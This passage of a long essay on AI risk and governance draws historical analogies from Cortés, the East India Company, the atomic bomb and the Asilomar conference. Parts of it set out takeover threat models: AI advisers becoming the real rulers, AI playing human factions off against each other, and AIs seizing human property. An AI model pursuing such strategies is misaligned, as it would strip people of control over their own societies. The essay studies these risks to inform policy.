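Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. A newcomer beats one rival, gains allies from the victory, and uses them against the next. Cortés recruited cities that resented Aztec rule, above all Tlaxcala. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. By the final siege, Spaniards made up about one per cent of that army.

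Historians object to calling this a victory of the few over the many. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it "misleading" to ask how a small group of Spaniards beat huge empires. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. The Tlaxcalans had their own aims, and the Spaniards were useful to them.

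This correction fits Kokotajlo's theory, which already depends on allies. The Tlaxcalans helped destroy their old enemy and ended the war as subjects of Spain, though with privileges that other peoples lacked. For AI, he imagines a war between people who follow AI advisers and people who don't. The first group wins, but by the end its advisers are the real rulers and have human followers to put down any revolt.

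### The East India Company

The English East India Company, founded by merchants in 1600, spent most of its first 150 years in India trading with the permission of local rulers, as was normal for Europeans in Asia. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, describes small expeditions and chartered companies that had to cultivate local allies. They were strong at sea largely because the big Asian states cared little about the sea.

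In 1756 the ruler of Bengal captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and then conspired with Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the ruler's army. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Mir Jafar's troops stood aside while Clive's 3,000 men routed a force of perhaps 50,000. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler and replaced him three years later. In 1765 it obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for a far larger army of Indian soldiers.

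Other Indian rulers understood what was happening. In 1780 Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas allied against the Company, and Mysore destroyed a British column that September. The Company's officials then bargained with the allies separately, winning over Hyderabad first and making peace with the Marathas in 1782. By 1790 both were fighting Mysore on the Company's side. The Company finally defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas in 1818.

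The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this history in a clip in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*. He worries most that AI will play people off against each other, as the East India Company did with Indian provinces, until they realise that it controls them. Many safety proposals assume instead that people can play AIs off against each other. A government that buys military AI from several suppliers, for instance, is counting on this.

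### When resistance stopped being possible

In a follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst harm comes a century later. He calls the time before that point the "window of opportunity". He imagines someone in the Americas in 1492 hearing of strangers from across the sea and wondering whether there will be time to learn their tactics, copy their weapons and unite against them. He concludes that there was not enough time, and he fears the same is true of AI.

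The lesson for timing is that the weaker side may recognise a common danger only when it is too late to unite against it. A response at that point would fail however well informed it was. In the decision model, this means a low w, the chance of warning in time. Governments that accept this would agree on how to respond to a dangerous AI before any of them had much to gain from siding with it.

The warning failed for different reasons in each case, and the remedies differ too. The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he landed, but they found out what cannon and cavalry could do by losing battles. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before he reached Peru, but the Incas had heard nothing about Mexico, eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell. Their emperor, Atahualpa, let Pizarro past his defences and came to meet him with an unarmed retinue. A reliable account from Mexico might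 have saved Atahualpa, so Peru is a good argument for sharing reports of AI accidents early, which takes little effort. India's rulers had that kind of information and even formed an alliance, but each could get better terms by leaving it. More warning would not have helped them much without some way to keep the alliance together.

### Smallpox and civil war

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument in 2020 was that disease, rather than the conquerors, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor along with a large part of the population. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed an emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the dispute over the succession became a civil war. Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

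He had two reasons for thinking disease secondary. First, 500 men facing an empire of five million are outnumbered 10,000 to one, and they would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one if disease killed nine-tenths of the population. Second, smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. But the death toll can understate the damage from an epidemic, which can break the chain of command by killing commanders, leave fields untended and set the survivors against each other.

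His other reason is that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months, through the captive emperor Moctezuma, before the disease arrived. This claim draws partly on a history William Prescott wrote in the 1840s. Dyck wants historians to escape Prescott's influence, and complains that many accounts of the conquest merely rework Cortés's own letters. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors and needed to convince the king that he had won him an empire, so he had strong reason to exaggerate his control. Matthew Restall, a leading historian of the conquest, doubts that Moctezuma was a captive at all during those months.

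Kokotajlo answers the whole objection with Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him. But Albuquerque captured ports and never tried to conquer the great states behind them. According to the Asian Review of Books, in another review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans in Asia at best held some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it. The East India Company did conquer large states without the help of a new disease, but it needed sixty years after Plassey to defeat its main rivals. In these four cases, then, a small force toppled an empire within a few years only where an epidemic had struck. The history supports the claim that a small force can end up in charge, but gives much less support to the claim that this can happen quickly. People who expect an AI to move faster have to base their argument on the properties of AI itself, such as how fast it works and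 how easily it can be copied.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

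Other expeditions failed more seriously. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the conquest of Mexico, led an expedition in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his men died in the snow of the Andes, and he arrived to find that a rival Spaniard had got there first. The Spanish invasion of Yucatán in 1527 failed, as did a second attempt in the 1530s. Ming China drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and again in 1522. Any estimate of how often small forces succeed has to include these failures, and Kokotajlo did not count them. Still, even a low success rate would be worrying if many AI systems had the chance to try and one success were enough.

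The failures also complicate the advice to unite. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. Pizarro could give orders to millions by holding the Inca emperor captive. A world that put all its AI systems under a single authority might be better at spotting danger, but whoever captured that authority would gain control of all the systems at once.

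### Would AIs respect property?

Cortés came from outside Aztec society and did not depend on its laws. People are building AI inside the societies it might threaten, and Guive Assadi thinks this could make a decisive difference. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting advanced AIs earn wages, own things and make contracts. He thinks they would then have reason to leave human property alone, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

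Assadi points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and take about a trillion dollars' worth of property. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs of differing ability would face the same problem, he argues, because if the most capable ones robbed humans for being obsolete, the weaker ones would expect the same treatment once they became obsolete themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but they rely on AIs still wanting to trade for human labour, and Assadi does not.

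He also disputes the conquest cases themselves, saying in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that conquerors seldom took everything. Moctezuma's family joined the Spanish nobility, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule. But keeping some property is a low standard for a good outcome, and most of the people Spain conquered were not royalty.

Assadi himself raises the hardest case, Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from Australia some 12,000 years ago, and he says that its small population gradually lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. British settlers arrived in 1803. After years of killing on both sides, the colonial government moved about 200 surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Assadi thinks the case differs from AI because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and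 the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan replies that the gap between AI and humans will presumably become that large too. Assadi agrees, but expects humans and AIs to have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

He explains Tasmania by saying that the settlers had nobody to negotiate with. This is doubtful, because in 1846 survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria about an agreement they said they had kept. Sharing a legal system did not save the Cherokees either. They had treaties with the United States, had adopted its style of farming and government, and won a case in its Supreme Court in 1832, yet the government drove them from their land. Assadi considers this a mistake even on selfish grounds, since it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, and he may be right.

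Filan adds that one theft might set off others. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to seize human property. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 AIs would do so is about 63 per cent. Assadi hopes that the other AIs would stop the first one to protect the system. He puts the risk of extinction or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk is that a single AI gets so far ahead that it needs nobody else.

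Although Assadi is much less worried than Kokotajlo, his plan also has a deadline. He does not think today's AIs should own property, because they lack lasting goals. But the plan works by making AIs depend on human institutions, so lawmakers would have to grant AIs such rights while they still needed human partners.

### Atlantis

One defender of the conquest analogy used a thought experiment to answer the point about AI coming from inside. Atlantis is an island empire in 1500, with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs so high that nobody can land without permission. Its people trade with Europe, buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen. Their religion forbids them to learn a European language or understand European ideas, so they are allowed to fire a gun but not to know how it works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to one and run nearly the whole economy, including research.

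The Europeans came gradually, as servants, on terms that the Atlanteans chose. If those facts make AI safe, they should make Atlantis safe too, which the story presents as very hard to believe. The strange laws represent a way AI could be worse than any past conqueror, because humans might never be able to keep up with advanced AI, however long they had. The Aztecs and Incas could in principle have learned to make steel and breed horses, given time. Japan did something similar after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and fifty years later it was winning a war against Russia.

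The story takes for granted part of what it is meant to show, which is that the Europeans have loyalties of their own and act together when it matters. Developers try to choose an AI's loyalties, and different AIs might side with different people. The Atlanteans also never hire one group of Europeans to explain what another is doing, whereas humans could use AI systems they trusted to explain what other systems were doing. But the story does show that the hosts can lose control even when the newcomers arrive slowly and peacefully. The Atlanteans' best protection is the cliffs, which let them decide how many Europeans to admit and what work to give them, but by 1800 the cliffs are useless because the Europeans are already inside.

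## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1968: the case for using a short political opening

Unlike the peoples Spain conquered, who learned too late what they were facing, a few physicists knew about the atomic bomb years in advance, and some of them tried to bring it under control before it existed. Writers who want early rules for AI argue from what happened next that a frightening new technology makes governments briefly willing to consider measures they would normally dismiss. Anyone who wants such measures, they conclude, should have them ready.

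Others see the same years as a reason to expect little from early rules. Every plan of the 1940s to put the bomb under international control failed. The agreement that lasted, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, when five countries already had nuclear weapons.

### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Each atom that broke apart would release particles that broke apart others, so a small start could grow into an enormous explosion. He patented the idea in 1934, before anyone knew which element would work, and later gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret.

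In December 1938, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin. He published almost immediately, despite his worries about the Nazi government. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), only Szilárd and one Soviet physicist had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years. Once fission was public, three more physicists thought of it within about a week.

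Szilárd asked the leading groups to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started their own project. Szilárd had filed his patent years earlier, but keeping the results secret required the agreement of everyone who could make the measurement, and he had only weeks to get it.

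Szilárd has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and successfully reducing the risk. Katja Grace checked this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. Szilárd's patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military to it. His other efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

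Ord's best example of a success is Szilárd getting Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite, which a reactor can use to slow neutrons down. German physicists got their own measurements wrong, gave up on graphite, and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists published correct figures in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem to have missed them, so publishing Fermi's might have made no difference either.

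In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard, the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace is more sceptical, because the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the programme's later acceleration. Ord's spending figures fit her view, since the government spent about $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The acceleration came after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 and found that the committee's chairman had filed away a British report on how to make a bomb and had not shown it to his scientists.

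The letter is also an awkward model for people who want to raise the alarm about AI, because it helped start a weapons programme. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, which forecasts that the US government will end up running development of the most advanced AI, mentions Szilárd as someone whose early warning met with disbelief. In 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme, but the Americans did not know this and carried on. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

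### Leaks, and when to do safety work

Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union either. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report in September 1941, two months after its completion. The Soviets learned about plutonium, a bomb material much easier to purify than uranium, in March 1943, about two years after American scientists isolated it. Ord estimates from cases like these that key ideas leaked two months to two years after each breakthrough.

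Ord applies this to the suggestion that AI developers make systems more powerful first and sort out safety just before the systems reach general intelligence. This strategy works only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop and do the safety work. Ord expects rivals to be close behind, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He concludes that safety research has to go on alongside development.

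Ord admits that Soviet spying may have been a special case, because it drew on communist sympathisers in Western universities and governments. But leads in AI may be short even without spies. Anthropic's Mythos model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, yet the company expected others to match it within six to eighteen months, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

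The bomb project settled one safety question early. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and satisfied themselves, three years before the first test, that this could not happen. Ord is glad that they checked, but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review. American bomb designers could make serious mistakes. In 1954 one of their hydrogen bombs exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

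### Bohr's appeal before the bomb existed

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to start discussing control of the atomic bomb before it was built. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, a year before Hiroshima. His memorandum to Roosevelt urged the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on international control. Roosevelt seemed to like the idea, but Churchill, who distrusted the Soviets, rejected it. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

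Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr's memorandum did not explain how control would work. But at first he needed only a conversation. Ord thinks the conversation would have given away very little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets, though he isn't sure it would have prevented an arms race. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb of his own anyway.

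American officials had a fair idea of how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the test still surprised most of American intelligence.

In a last attempt in July 1945, Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to offer Japan clear terms of surrender before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) treats the Manhattan Project as proof that scientists have considerable influence and must use it responsibly. Ord credits the atomic scientists with real foresight and some successes, but does not find it clear that they did good overall.

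### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, international control became official American policy for a while. Zaidi and Dafoe think two conditions made this possible. The bomb was spectacular enough to widen the range of policies politicians would consider, and the war had been so terrible that ordinary diplomacy seemed to have failed. Scientists from the Manhattan Project formed groups to campaign for control, and their new fame got them a hearing. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, came round to the idea because the bomb had not made the Soviets any easier to negotiate with.

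The State Department published its most detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in March 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led the thinking behind it. He and his fellow consultants believed that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate their own power stations. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

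Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch changed it. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Soviet right to veto the punishment, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the Americans gave up anything important. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time, and the veto would stay.

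Each government was asking the other to go first, which created the same commitment problem that Turanshah had with his father's officers. Nothing would make the Americans hand over their bombs once they knew where the Soviet uranium was, or stop the Soviets from building their own once the American bombs were gone.

By the middle of 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected an agreement, and both kept negotiating for propaganda. The American military tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

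The American plan also contained a technical mistake. Its designers thought they could "denature" uranium so that it would work in a power station but not in a bomb, which is impossible. As Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Lilienthal later accepted that the whole approach had been misguided, because atomic energy had not turned out as he and other experts expected. This partly supports Hanson's view that people plan badly for technologies they have little experience of. If the Soviets had accepted the plan, governments would soon have had to rewrite it.

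### The treaty of 1968

The next institutions were more modest. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. A year later President Eisenhower proposed an agency to share civilian nuclear technology while discouraging its use for weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved did not believe anyone could stop it, and Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new order around it.

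Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others gave up the right to build them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants, in return for access to civilian technology. The treaty has held better than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

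Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, explain why this treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed. The Soviet Union saw Baruch's offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the late 1960s each superpower could devastate the other, and both preferred that no other country could do the same. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in holding back together.

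### What the later agreement left out

The history from 1938 to 1968 supports both acting during a short political opening and expecting agreement later, but the later agreement aimed for less. The plans of 1946 would have left no country with a bomb, whereas under the treaty of 1968 the superpowers kept tens of thousands and most other countries were expected to have none. If a world without the bomb was ever a realistic aim, it was while one country had a handful of bombs and its rival had none.

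The 1968 treaty also came after the Cuban missile crisis. In the decision model, waiting until 1968 looks like a good choice partly because L, the loss from a nuclear war, did not occur in the meantime, and nobody can tell from one case how likely it was. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) complains that people choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, such as the managed arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe avoid relying on the ending, which one large shock could have changed, and learn more from how officials behaved.

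The opening produced no international agreement on the bomb, which is a serious problem for anyone who recommends using such an opening. Even so, starting before a full agreement was possible had some value, because the IAEA had already existed for eleven years when negotiators in 1968 needed somebody to carry out inspections.

Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack. They see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. If the leading country can always gain by getting further ahead, AI rivals may never reach a stalemate like the one in the 1960s that led to the treaty of 1968.

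### How far AI resembles the bomb

Many critics reject the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy, while the bomb was a single kind of weapon. The negotiators of 1946 faced a milder version of this problem, since they also hoped atomic energy would provide cheap electricity and new medicines. Röhrlich adds that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work has never been obvious, and that most proliferation crises have been arguments about where to draw it. But few businesses depended on atomic energy in 1946, whereas restricting AI now would cost its existing users a great deal. K, the cost of acting early, is therefore higher for AI than it was for the bomb.

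AI is also harder to detect than nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away. Training the largest AI models requires huge data centres and advanced chips, so several proposals focus on chips. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without a mine or enrichment plant, so chip controls work better against rival developers than against theft.

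The dispute over how dangerous AI is does more to weaken the argument for using an opening, because the opening of 1945 followed the destruction of two cities. No comparable event has demonstrated the dangers of AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe accept that its accident risks are subtler and depend more on theory. But public fear can grow without a disaster. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and he finds it striking that people are reacting before they have really felt its effects.

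Unlike the bomb, which governments built, AI is built by companies. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the nuclear comparison is leading AI policy astray. She thinks other critics have paid too little attention to who is in command, to how nuclear safety differs from AI safety, and to talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project to acquire advanced AI first, and the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

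Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful on the question of command. An American president can order a nuclear launch on his own authority, and the head of an AI company can make an equally personal decision to release a model. Both arrangements worry people, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to strike first. But a nuclear launch could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from releasing a model comes later, if some users use it to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with these threats, and a race to build advanced AI would leave it with less of both.

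Her argument suggests starting with national law. LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly consider governing AI at home both harder and more urgent than international frameworks in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*. The history partly supports this view. The main lasting result of the opening in the United States was a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed a year after Hiroshima. It put the American programme under a civilian commission, after scientists had campaigned against a bill that the military supported. But it also stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, partly because wartime secrecy had kept most members of Congress from knowing about Roosevelt's agreements with Churchill. Britain then built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

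### Proposals for AI that copy the bomb

Several current proposals take their design from nuclear history, as Hatz's review shows, and each has its own deadline.

| Proposal | Nuclear model | When it would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A government programme to get the most advanced AI first | Manhattan Project | Before China gets there |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence | Mutual assured destruction | Before one state can protect its data centres from attack |
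| Chips for Peace, which combines domestic rules and shared benefits with limits on chips for countries that stay out | Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace | While a few countries control the supply of chips |
| International control of dangerous AI work | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Before governments come to rely on systems of their own |
| A US–Chinese agreement to stop the most dangerous models from spreading | Non-Proliferation Treaty | While only the two countries can build them |

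The Manhattan Project can be a model for opposite purposes. Craig Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, wants an effort on that scale to deal with the dangers of AI, while the commission on China wanted one to win a race. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is an attempt to deliberately create the mutual vulnerability that the superpowers took two decades to reach.

The failure of the Baruch Plan has also led some people to make more modest proposals. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI still wants countries to give up some control over AI, but would design the treaty to make this politically easier.

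### Ferguson's comparison with 1945 to 1949

Ferguson uses the nuclear comparison to argue for acting now. He sees two barely controlled races, one between the United States and China and the other among American AI companies, which he compares to the warring mafia families in *The Godfather*. The US government has chosen not to restrain either race. On 2 June 2026, the date of Ferguson's paper, President Trump signed an order that only asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

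Ferguson compares the present to the four years when only the United States had the bomb. The AI model Mythos had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system used for critical infrastructure, and he expected the United States to have such models at least six months before China did. He fears that China may act before America can exploit this advantage. The obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist.

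He proposes a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and an American–Chinese regime to stop models at the level of Mythos from spreading. He acknowledges that the first Cold War seems to count against his proposal, since the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. But he argues that China should want to talk now because being behind leaves it vulnerable to a pre-emptive American attack.

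The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it built a bomb. Ferguson thinks China has more to fear, because Truman's government showed restraint that he does not see in Washington today. But a frightened China might build faster or, as he warns, move against Taiwan. Boudreaux and colleagues add that a rival is unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. Ferguson quotes Anthropic's advice of May 2026 that American policy should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". A Chinese official who read that would have much the same reason to distrust an American offer as the Soviets had in 1946.

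There is also very little time. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and estimated that others would match it by October 2027 at the latest. A regime to stop such models from spreading would have to be working before then, whereas the nuclear treaty came 23 years after the first bomb. Ferguson's proposal for the companies needs no agreement with China and could take effect sooner. However, a week after his paper appeared, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

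## Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference: the case for early rules that can be loosened

Ferguson's proposal depends on rival developers agreeing to hold back, as biologists did in 1974, when they postponed some of the most promising experiments in their field because they feared creating new diseases. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as scientists learned that the danger was small. Advocates of early AI governance like this case because it suggests that starting early need not do much harm if the rules are easy to relax.

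### From the first experiments to the pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes it in will copy it every time it divides, and may also make the protein that the added gene encodes. In 1969, Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University, suggested that bacteria could produce human hormones this way, as Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

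In 1971 Janet Mertz, a Stanford student, said at a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene from person to person. He urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues he postponed the experiment.

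Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, working with another of Berg's students, got frog DNA into bacteria by a much easier method. Many laboratories could now do such experiments, so restraint by one was no longer enough. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. The biggest worries, according to *Trust in Science*, were about genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and viruses that cause cancer.

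Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), another of her case studies for MIRI, found that everyone observed the pause, although some scientists disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. The biologists stopped the experiments and announced the pause in *Science* and *Nature*. Szilárd, by contrast, had asked physicists only to stop publishing. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* points out that the resulting silence in an American journal convinced Soviet physicists that their suspicions about a bomb were right.

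### What the rules required

About 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They included 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The organisers expected no consensus and hoped to avoid a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and universities if the research hurt anyone. His talk frightened many listeners, and the next day the participants overwhelmingly backed a set of recommendations. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 appeal but voted against the recommendations.

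The conference recommended that most experiments resume under safeguards and that a few of the riskiest remain off limits. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles it adopted, which were that scientists should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Nobody could measure that risk yet. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the first estimates would have to be intuitive and that scientists would improve them as they learned more.

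In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed | Example of an experiment at this level in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Open benches, hand-washing, disinfection of surfaces and waste | DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Warning signs, limited access, safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of spray | Random pieces of plant DNA |
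| P3 | Entry through double doors or an airlock, air flowing inwards, safety cabinets for most work | Random pieces of mouse DNA, in weakened bacteria |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed zone, glove boxes, a shower on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air | Random pieces of monkey or human DNA, in weakened bacteria |

The guidelines also graded the bacteria and required that no more than one in 100 million cells of the weakened strains survive outside the laboratory. Grace reports that these strains later proved hardier than their designers had thought.

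With these precautions, scientists could study the danger while exposing the public to little of it. In a P4 laboratory in Maryland, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, fed the bacteria to mice and injected other mice with them. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had infected none of the animals. Other scientists found that the standard laboratory strain survives poorly in the human gut, and that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process. The NIH relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, after which most experiments with the standard strain could be done at P1. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

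Outside oversight continued after the rules were loosened. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the NIH still requires each institution to have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community.

### What the case shows about starting early

The guidelines came before any known accident, and work done under them produced the evidence for relaxing them. In the decision model, this kept K low, because the burden of the rules shrank as scientists learned that the danger was unlikely. The guidelines probably also raised w, the chance of warning in time, since scientists might have discovered a dangerous organism while it was still confined to a sealed laboratory.

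In the race to make human insulin, the rules affected who won but did not hold the technology back for long. Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, built its insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules were looser for synthetic DNA than for DNA from human cells. Its rivals from Harvard used human DNA and had to take their experiment to a British military laboratory with the strictest containment. Genentech won in 1978, and its insulin went on sale in 1982.

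The NIH's relaxation of its guidelines seems to show that regulators loosen rules when the science supports it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly everyone who had to follow the guidelines wanted them relaxed, and the results happened to support them. We don't know whether the NIH would have kept the guidelines strict if the results had been worrying and the scientists had still wanted to go ahead. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from companies with far more money.

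Grace also found that the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, so they did not act early in the sense many AI safety advocates mean. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled spending little time on dangers more than five years away. Asilomar therefore supports making rules after a technology is first demonstrated and before its first accident. It gives much weaker support to writing rules now for superintelligence, which nobody has built.

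### Mayors, companies and self-policing

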